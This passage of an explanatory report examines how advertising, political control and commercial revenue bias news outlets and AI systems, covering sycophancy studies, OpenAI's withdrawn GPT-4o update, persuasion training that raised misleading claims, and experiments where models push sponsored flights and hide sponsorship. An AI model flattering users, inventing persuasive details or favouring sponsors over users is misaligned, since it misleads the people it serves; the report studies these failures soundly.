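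The researchers found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more with them over the previous two years. The bias was smaller where newspapers competed with one another for readers, and larger where online platforms competed with them for advertising. This refines the claim that competition improves the news, since the effect depends on whether the competition is for readers or for advertising. The researchers also found evidence, which they call suggestive, that less coverage led to more road deaths.

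*Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) examined recommendations of mutual funds, which pool and invest many people's savings, between 1997 and 2002. It compared three American personal finance magazines (*Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*) with *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Editors at the magazines had publicly denied that advertisers influenced them.

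Each year *Money* published a list of 100 recommended funds. A fund had a 3.0% chance of making the list if its company had spent more than $1 million on advertising in the magazine over the past year, and a 1.3% chance if its company had not advertised there. Good funds might advertise more, so Reuter and Zitzewitz adjusted for past returns, fees, size, independent ratings and advertising elsewhere. An extra $1 million of advertising in *Money* still raised a typical fund's chance from about 0.5% to 0.7%. They estimate that eight or nine funds on each list were included because of advertising. At the other two magazines, advertising accounted for more than a fifth of the favourable mentions.

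The researchers found that advertising increased favourable mentions more than unfavourable ones. If editors had written about the advertisers only because readers liked them, criticism should have increased as well as praise. The researchers concluded that bias, conscious or not, was the most likely explanation.

Neither newspaper showed the same pattern. Mutual funds supplied between 15% and 28% of the magazines' advertising revenue, but only 3.8% of the Journal's and 1.1% of the Times's. This suggests that depending on one industry is more dangerous than depending on advertising in general. The newspapers may also have had stricter editors, and the Journal column in the study mostly reported news and seldom recommended funds.

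The bias affected where people put their money. After a favourable mention in one of the magazines, a fund had an inflow of about 7–8% of its size over the next year. Yet readers lost little from the bias, because the funds that advertising had pushed off the lists did no better than the ones that replaced them. Many funds were of similar quality, so an editor could favour an advertiser without choosing a bad fund. At *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney*, readers would have earned more if the magazine had recommended the funds with the lowest fees.

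*Consumer Reports* accepts no advertising, which protected it from bias towards advertisers but did not make it good at picking investments. Its recommended American share funds earned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds, although the gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for risk.

### Italian television under Berlusconi

A change of government can reveal political influence on a broadcaster, because the people with power over it change while the broadcaster and its sources of income stay the same. S&P's switch to charging issuers revealed the influence of payers in much the same way. *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (Durante and Knight, 2012) uses the Italian election of 2001, which brought Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition to power. Berlusconi already owned the country's largest commercial television company,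 and his government now also had influence over RAI, the public broadcaster.

Public television news moved to the right. Some shift would be natural, since ministers make more news than the opposition does, but viewers seem to have noticed a larger one. Many changed their favourite news programme, which tended to expose them to more left-leaning coverage. According to Durante and Knight, this switching offset only part of the shift in public television's content.

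Viewers may find omitted political news harder to notice than slanted political news. *Panem et circenses* examined more than 20,000 hours of Italian news transcripts from around the 2011 financial crisis, when Berlusconi was again prime minister. It found that public news shifted from hard news towards lighter subjects, hence the title, which is Latin for "bread and circuses". A government in trouble may gain more from a long report on a murder trial than from a flattering report on the economy, which viewers could compare with their own bills.

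### Hungary before and after Orbán

Viktor Orbán's party went further in Hungary. It won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010 and rewrote the media laws. Parliament then appointed only the party's own candidates to the council that oversees broadcasting, for nine-year terms. On paper, the state broadcaster had a public mandate and protection from advertisers, because the law required balanced news and public money paid for most of its work.

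Orbán lost power in the spring of 2026. On 7 July the main public news channel, M1, suspended its news programmes and apologised for having lied to the public for many years. Federalna's *Mađarska privremeno obustavila informativni program javnog servisa* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the channel also promised that the service would become independent and credible. According to The Munich Eye's *Hungary Initiates Major Overhaul of Public Media with Broadcast Suspension*, viewers saw a black screen with the apology for nearly four hours.

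Such an admission is rare, but M1 made it while a new government was taking control and did not identify a single false report, so it is not a careful account of what went wrong. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had campaigned against what he called party propaganda and had good reason to welcome the apology. Јаковљевић (2026) reported in *Државни медији у Мађарској без информативног програма* that Orbán called the suspension "despotic" and urged people to follow private media friendly to him.

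Hungary's public channel M1 resumed its news broadcasts on 20 August after 44 days, according to Il Post's *La tv pubblica ungherese ha ripreso a trasmettere i telegiornali* (2026). The government had ordered the suspension and had promised to restore the public media's independence, according to Miquet's *Hongrie : la chaîne publique M1 reprend ses journaux d'information* (2026). A government with the power to take a propaganda channel off the air could also use it to silence an honest one.

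By November the government had set up new companies to run the broadcaster and the national news agency, and planned to cut up to 160 jobs. According to Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026), the reform guarantees independence in law but centralises control. Federalna reported in July that the permanent managers would be chosen by open competition. The first serious test of the new arrangements will come when journalists at M1 have a story that embarrasses Magyar.

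### The United States and Britain

American public broadcasting lost its federal funding without any such takeover. Congress used to fund local stations through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit it created in 1967. It usually approved the money two years in advance, so that politicians could not easily use the next budget to punish a programme. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused the national networks NPR and PBS of bias, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved. The corporation's board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

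Stations now depend more on listeners, donors and corporate sponsors. That may free them from pressure by Congress, but it gives them more reason to please donors. A station whose donors mostly share one political outlook could drift towards it without anyone telling it to.

In October 2024 the BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* misleadingly edited Trump's speech of 6 January 2021. It joined two genuine excerpts, spoken almost an hour apart, so that he seemed to call directly for violence. Just over a year later The Daily Telegraph published a leaked memo in which a former adviser on editorial standards criticised the edit. The BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned within days.

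The edit does not fit easily into either category used so far, because neither British ministers nor the BBC's audience clearly wanted it. Critics blamed the political views of the staff, while the BBC's chairman called it an error of judgement. If the critics are right, protecting journalists from funders and advertisers can let the journalists' own preferences influence coverage more. The BBC's standards committee had also discussed the edit months before the leak, so the BBC had detected the problem internally without correcting it publicly.

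The resignations came at an awkward time because the BBC's royal charter, which sets out its duties and governance, expires at the end of 2027. The government opened its review of the charter in December 2025, and the funding options included advertising, subscriptions and a reformed licence fee. Soroka and colleagues' results are a weak reason for caution about advertising, because they compared so few countries. Meanwhile, BBC journalists have had to report on the ministers deciding the BBC's future.

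### What keeps a public broadcaster independent

The BBC and Orbán's M1 both had public money and a duty to be fair, so those two features cannot be enough. The best-supported additional safeguard is appointment rules that keep the government from choosing who runs the broadcaster. The Italian studies show that coverage can change with political control. Soroka and colleagues' index of legal independence, which includes appointments and dismissals, is related to what viewers learn. But none of these studies isolates the effect of a particular rule.

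Long terms of office can make things worse, as they did in Hungary, because they protect whoever was appointed. Staggered terms help. If one seat on a nine-member board falls vacant each year, a government that lasts four years can fill only four seats, one short of a majority. A party that governs for sixteen years, as Orbán's did, would still fill them all. Requiring the opposition's consent for some appointments would guard against that, but seats might stay empty when the parties cannot agree.

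Funding settled for several years should make it harder to punish a broadcaster for a single programme, but this claim rests mostly on reasoning. Soroka and colleagues measured how much of a broadcaster's income was public, and did not test how long the funding was guaranteed. A legislature can also withdraw the guarantee. In the United States, funding approved two years in advance did not protect the stations once a majority in Congress wanted to stop paying.

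An outside complaints body can order a broadcaster to admit an error that its managers would rather ignore. How much this improves accuracy in Britain is difficult to measure, because Ofcom's code covers both the BBC and its commercial rivals, leaving no comparable group without it. Viewers may complain about a false statement, but few will complain that a broadcaster left out a car recall they never heard of. The complaints body also needs protection from political control, since Orbán's party controlled Hungary's media regulator as well as the broadcaster.

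Published corrections have the least evidence behind them, because none of these studies tests their effect. They should help by creating a public record, provided that they identify the statement, its date and what was wrong with it. M1's apology did none of this, so viewers could not tell which of its past reports to disbelieve. Counting corrections would be a poor way to rank broadcasters, because one that corrects 200 errors a year may be more careless than one that corrects 20, or more willing to admit mistakes. An auditor could tell which by checking a random sample of bulletins for errors and recording how many the broadcaster had already corrected.

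## How commercial revenue affects the answers of AI systems

An AI company can gain from an inaccurate answer if the user likes it and comes back, if it helps a business customer win sales, or if it suits an advertiser. Outsiders rarely see how companies weigh these gains against accuracy, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. OpenAI has also published an account of an update that went wrong.

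### Users trust models that agree with them

People who ask an AI system for advice tend to rate it more highly when it takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

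That 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase, because it matches the average for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). The 51 comes from forum posts in which other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero and a model could differ from the forum only by approving more often. The ordinary requests for advice are a fairer comparison. People approved of the user's action in 39% of those cases, so if the gap is in percentage points, the models approved in about 87%.

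The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

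A company that sells subscriptions or advertising gains when users return, so these results suggest a commercial reward for sycophancy. The evidence is indirect, because participants stated their intentions after a single conversation and paid nothing. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the results may reflect people's dislike of hearing that they were wrong more than their enjoyment of hearing that they were right.

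Participants frequently described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of how people judge a source they cannot check. Users could correct the mistake if they learned that the advice was bad, but they may never find out, because a dispute such as a quarrel between two friends has no published answer to check the advice against.

### The GPT-4o update

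The best-documented case of user approval distorting a model's answers is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models using several scores, called reward signals. Some measure whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal determines which answers the training favours.

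For example, suppose a candid reply scores 8 for correctness and 5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If correctness has 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5.

OpenAI's update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

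OpenAI's tests before launch did not detect the model's sycophancy. The launch process included no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval.

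OpenAI finished the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change the training methods and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

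OpenAI did not mention revenue in its account, and it had an obvious interest in presenting the episode as an oversight. Still, the episode shows that a company can put users' approval ahead of expert doubts without anyone outside asking it to. It also shows that the pressure to please users has a limit, because OpenAI quickly withdrew a model that its test users had liked. The change was easy to notice because it was abrupt and affected a product with 500 million weekly users. A model that became slightly more flattering every month might not have provoked the same response.

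### How much flattery users want

If users always preferred more flattery, competition would push companies to supply more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether they do with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, estimate a tax bill or split $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to one of two chatbots. One resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

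The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it flattered users in every task. Yet it made people's choices less polarised. Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices typically vary). The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. In a separate survey, 82% of 249 researchers had predicted that it would widen the gap.

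The most likely explanation is that the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. Someone leaning towards giving the stranger most of the money still heard some reasons to keep it. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user's view, and the gap between the two groups was about as wide as with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore did harm by cancelling out the benefit of the advice.

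Users did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though the second result is statistically weak. These differences are tiny, but they would have to go the other way for competition to push companies toward flattery.

This is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred an affirming chatbot to a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared a moderately sycophantic chatbot with a very sycophantic one. People may like some flattery but dislike too much, much as readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model want a newspaper to slant its reporting only part of the way towards their beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already be close to the amount of flattery users like best.

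To measure the supply of sycophancy, the researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave, on average, more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy did not rise significantly after 2024. Commercial competition has therefore not visibly made models more sycophantic in recent years, but it has not removed sycophancy either.

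The experiment may understate the harm in more personal matters. Its conversations lasted about three minutes and mostly concerned unfamiliar economic problems, where people had little pride at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects when someone's identity or ego is involved, as in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

Choices can also be less polarised without being well calibrated. The more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. An investor who makes the same choice with more confidence might not get a second opinion.

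### Training models to win over an audience

Businesses also use AI to write advertisements, campaign messages and social media posts, where success means persuading someone. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to do this better. The title refers to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. Their training had three steps:

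1. The model writes two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story.
2. Twenty simulated people choose the message they prefer. Each is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing a character with a different biography.
3. The training makes the model more likely to write messages like the winner.

The table shows the results of a version of the training in which the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices. The researchers used another AI model, GPT-4o, to identify misleading messages, and checked its accuracy against human judgements.

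| Task and model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

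Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, it reported the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Invented details like these can make a message more vivid, and the audience had no way to check them.

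The paper's abstract makes the effects sound larger. It reports a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The second figure is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The "sales" and "votes" are the preferences of simulated people. In one check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

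The experiment is good evidence that training for an audience's approval can make a model less truthful when nothing in the training penalises falsehood. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the two messages in each training comparison came from the same model and El and Zou did not vary the number of rivals. A monopoly that trained its model for clicks might get the same result. A real seller also faces returns, bad reviews and lawsuits if its product descriptions are false, whereas El and Zou set the expected penalty for shading to zero.

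### What companies promised about advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. Only adults on the free version or the cheap Go subscription see the advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels them, separates them visually from the answer, keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and does not let advertisers see conversations. By August 2026 OpenAI had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

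Advertisers bid for the space in an auction and pay by the view or by the click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). OpenAI also considers how well each advertisement suits the conversation, so a meal-kit company could win a place beside a recipe even if a carmaker bid more. Microsoft and Google also sell advertisements in their AI search products. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, including sponsored links and product placements that the user did not ask for. No AI company is publicly known to auction places inside the text of an answer.

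OpenAI separates advertisements from answers, which guards against the most direct kind of influence, such as a hotel chain paying for a recommendation. Some incentives remain, however. If advertisers pay by the view, the company earns more when people keep chatting, which gives it another reason to please them. If advertisers pay by the click, it earns more when people leave an answer still wanting to buy something. For example, a user who learns how to repair a washing machine for $20 is unlikely to click on an advertisement for a new one.

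OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This does not show that the answers stayed the same, because users would not lose trust over a slant they could not detect. Reuter and Zitzewitz found the bias at personal finance magazines only by comparing recommendations with advertising spending.

Researchers could check ChatGPT in a similar way. OpenAI lets free users turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages, so a researcher could ask the same shopping questions on accounts with and without advertisements and count how often each advertiser's products appear in the answers. This would miss any influence on the model's training, because that would affect both accounts. To detect such influence, the researcher could compare how often ChatGPT recommended a company's products before and after the company started advertising,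 using similar companies that did not advertise as a control.

### What models do when they have sponsors

Several research teams have tested what happens without such a separation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as travel-booking assistants. The models' standing instructions, which the user does not see, encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at about half the price.

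Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of users who seemed poor. This tailoring makes the slant harder to detect, since two users who compare their answers may have received different advice.

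The models rarely lied about the flights but often left out information. When users asked to book a particular unsponsored airline, some models brought up a sponsored alternative without disclosing the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 89%. Claude was still among the best models at resisting the sponsor, so a test of recommendations alone would have missed its failure to disclose.

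*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. In another experiment, a user in financial distress asked for help from a model instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. The two OpenAI models mentioned a lender or this kind of loan in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96% of theirs.

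Users could defend against the flight recommendations by asking for a neutral comparison table first. This cut the rate of these recommendations from 47% to 1% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. The table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the worse deal obvious. But users have to suspect a problem before they think to ask for a table, and it cannot help if the model leaves out the better product.

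The rates depend heavily on the method. Like Wu and colleagues, Maier and colleagues used an AI model to judge the replies. In their first attempt, one judge ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the sponsored rate was 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they expected. They also got only 45% for GPT-4o, where the original results implied about 71%. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model since then.

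These experiments measure how readily a model follows a business's instructions when they conflict with the user's interests. They do not show that ChatGPT's real advertisements influence its answers, since OpenAI has promised not to give its model such instructions. They apply more directly to travel sites and shops that build assistants on another company's model. The AI company might gain nothing when a user books the expensive flight, but it gains the travel site as a customer by selling a model that does what the site wants.

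An earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that instructing models to include ads in their replies lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. Ordinary tests of ability could miss most of the problem, because a model can keep nearly all its knowledge and still recommend the wrong flight.

### Customers, reputation and the law

Business customers have a strong reason to demand accuracy when errors cost them money. Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a refund that the airline's policy did not allow, and the airline had to honour it. Such a company can test rival models on its own refund rules and buy the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

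Business customers punish AI providers for errors that cost them money, which are not always the errors that hurt the public. An airline, for example, would lose nothing if its chatbot persuaded passengers to buy a more expensive ticket than they needed. An employer that buys an assistant for its own staff has interests closer to the user's, because it suffers if an employee relies on a false answer.

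A company can have good reason to protect its reputation when users can see what it does. Users can easily check Anthropic's promise to carry no advertisements, and breaking it would seriously harm the company because anyone could post a screenshot of a sponsored link. OpenAI's promise that advertisements do not affect answers is harder to check, so breaking it would carry less risk. Investors could weaken a company's concern for its reputation by demanding faster growth, as they may have done at Moody's after it went public.

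Consumer protection law adds a penalty that does not depend on users noticing the problem. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Wu and colleagues point out that these can include ranking products by payment while appearing objective, so a company whose AI system behaved in some of the ways they observed could be breaking the law.

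The FTC began a new inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

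A subpoena demands evidence but does not establish that a company broke the law, and the reported demands are not mainly about accuracy. The law is also better suited to some failures than others. A regulator can check a false claim about a watch case against the product, or a hidden sponsorship against a contract, but would struggle to prove that a chatbot agreed too readily with someone about a quarrel.

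### Differences between commercial companies

Commercial models differ greatly in how often they guess, so commercial funding alone does not determine how truthful a model is. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, for those a model does not answer correctly, calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it did not know. The firm calls the result the "hallucination rate".

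| Model | Company | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not stated | 4% |

The OpenAI figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The models used different effort settings, which control how much computing a model uses on each question. This makes the comparison inexact, but the settings seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4% and 59%.

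A model with a high guessing rate can give about as many false answers as one with a low rate. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest gives about six false answers. One that answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrong on 10% of the rest gives five. The rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it lacks the correct answer, which its developer can influence through training.

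The companies' sources of income do not predict these rates. Large business customers matter a great deal to Anthropic, while OpenAI gets about half its revenue from consumers, yet their models guess at fairly similar rates. Google, whose parent company earns most of its money from advertising, has the lowest rates. Three companies are too few to show that funding has no effect, but other differences between them matter more here.

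Google's assistant did much worse in an earlier test of a different skill, answering questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries check answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Across the four assistants, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

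Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. That test used 2025 versions of the assistants, so the result is compatible with the low guessing rates of Google's 2026 models, but it shows that a ranking of companies can change with the skill tested and the year. The journalists also worked for organisations that competed with AI assistants for audiences and had an interest in getting proper credit for their work. They judged only commercial assistants, so their results cannot show whether a public one would have done better.

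### Revenue, training or limited ability

Many of the errors in the news tests probably have little to do with revenue. An assistant that names last year's prime minister as the current one, for example, has more likely relied on old training data or misread a web page. Revenue could still affect how often a company lets its model answer when the evidence is weak, because users may prefer a confident reply to "I don't know". But tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance also encourage guessing, and a public laboratory could train its models to do well on the same tests.

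The cause of sycophancy is more disputed. Many researchers blame preference training. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that this puts too much emphasis on the user. They gave four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models factual questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models sometimes gave the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, but did so far more often when the same claim seemed to come from a credible outside source. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, the models usually gave the source's answer.

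The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim still changed the answers by about as much. This suggests that the models were not simply trying to win the user's approval at that moment. They seem to give too much weight to unsupported claims in general, although a claim influenced them more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

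This does not rule out preference training as a cause. A model that earned high ratings for accepting users' claims could have learned a general habit of deferring to whatever it is told, and would keep that habit when the user was not looking. The experiment tested only finished models, so it cannot show how they came to behave that way.

It also suggests that sycophancy is hard to remove without making a model more stubborn when it is wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The suggestion was correct in half of these questions, so Opus 5 also kept its wrong answers more often. Both models come from one company with one set of investors, so the source of funding cannot explain the difference.

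Commercial influence is clearest in the experiments with sponsors, because little else would explain a model recommending a flight at twice the price. The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. OpenAI had commercial reasons to care whether users liked the model, but the flattery came from a training signal based on users' clicks. A government laboratory that trained a free chatbot on the same clicks could have made the same mistake without a commercial motive.

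## Whether public and nonprofit AI systems would be more truthful

Several public and nonprofit laboratories have built language models and published unusually full accounts of how they trained them. These accounts show what developers do when they have no shareholders to satisfy, and tests of the models give some idea of whether their answers are more truthful than those of commercial models.

### The systems available in 2026

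Apertus, Switzerland's public language model, is the best documented. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released version 1.5 in July 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The Canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to search parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

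The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, makes the OLMo models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised it a total of $152 million, about half each, so one of its main donors profits from spending on AI. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the latest models perform almost as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 models of similar size, though they were trained on about a sixth as much text.

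| System | Main source of money | Who runs it | How it learned to answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public funds | Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL | Example answers, rewards for answers a program can check, then preference training |
| OLMo 3 | Donations, US research grants and Nvidia | Ai2, a nonprofit | Example answers, preference training, then rewards for answers a program can check |
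| EuroLLM | EU research grants and public supercomputers | A group of European universities and companies | Mainly example answers |
| SEA-LION | Singapore's government | AI Singapore, a national research programme | Recent versions adapt companies' models, including Alibaba's Qwen |

Most people who use these models directly are researchers and software developers. Public AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such models, offers Apertus to everyone else through a chat website. Public AI's partners include Amazon and Intel.

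A public service can also use a private company's model. In January 2026, the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its GOV.UK website. A ministry that does this can write the model's instructions, choose the documents it draws on and test its answers, but the company has already done most of the training. Private firms also build services on public models, so a public mandate may cover the model, the service or both.

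### The arguments for and against

Advocates of public AI argue that it removes the commercial reward for pleasing people. If someone asks a chatbot whether a herbal remedy will cure their arthritis, hears that the evidence is poor and closes the window in annoyance, a company may lose a subscriber. A free public service would lose no revenue and would save the computing costs of any further messages. It can therefore accept lower user ratings in exchange for better advice.

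Public developers also have less reason to keep their methods secret. If they publish the training data and the model at each stage, outsiders can look for the source of a distortion instead of guessing from the answers. The security researcher Bruce Schneier writes in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024) that a public option would set a standard for private services to beat. On this view, a public option could improve companies' answers even if few people used it.

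The case against public AI is that it replaces commercial pressures with pressures from government. Besley and Prat expected state-owned media to be the easiest for a government to influence, and a ministry that pays for a chatbot has similar power over it. Public developers also need users, because a finance minister will ask what the money achieved. Downloads and satisfaction scores are easier to report than errors avoided. A service that saves money when people stop using it may also give short answers that omit what they needed to know.

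Critics can also argue that a weaker public model would give more wrong answers. If a company's model gets 5% of medical questions wrong and a public model gets 15% wrong, patients are better off with the company's model unless its answers are heavily slanted. A health ministry might do more for accuracy by testing several private models and renting the best one than by building its own. Supporters of public ownership would then need other reasons for it, such as privacy or independence from foreign suppliers.

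### How a public team trained its model

Freedom from shareholders did not lead the Apertus team to make truthfulness its main training goal. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe two rounds of preference training:

1. In the first round, 24 models answered the same questions. A large Qwen model scored each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and how well it followed instructions. Training then favoured the answer with the highest average over the one with the lowest.
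2. In the second round, Apertus wrote several answers to each question itself, and a smaller Qwen model scored them for helpfulness alone.

The larger version of Apertus went through both rounds, but the smaller version went through only the second, so its preference training never scored truthfulness separately. The team made this change to speed up training, after finding that the four scores were highly correlated.

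The change could still do harm even though the scores for helpfulness and truthfulness are highly correlated. If the two scores agree on 950 out of 1,000 answers, the other 50 may include the flattering or overconfident answers that a separate truthfulness score is meant to catch. The team did not report testing how the change affected sycophancy.

With the first version of Apertus, the team also published a charter under which answers should be accurate and based on verified facts (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). For version 1.5, the team used feedback based on this charter in a final training stage, but only for the smaller model. It skipped the stage for the larger model because early trials had made that model worse at mathematics. After the release, the team traced the problem to a mismatch in the software settings. A public body, like a company, can fail to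 apply its stated values because of a technical mistake and a deadline.

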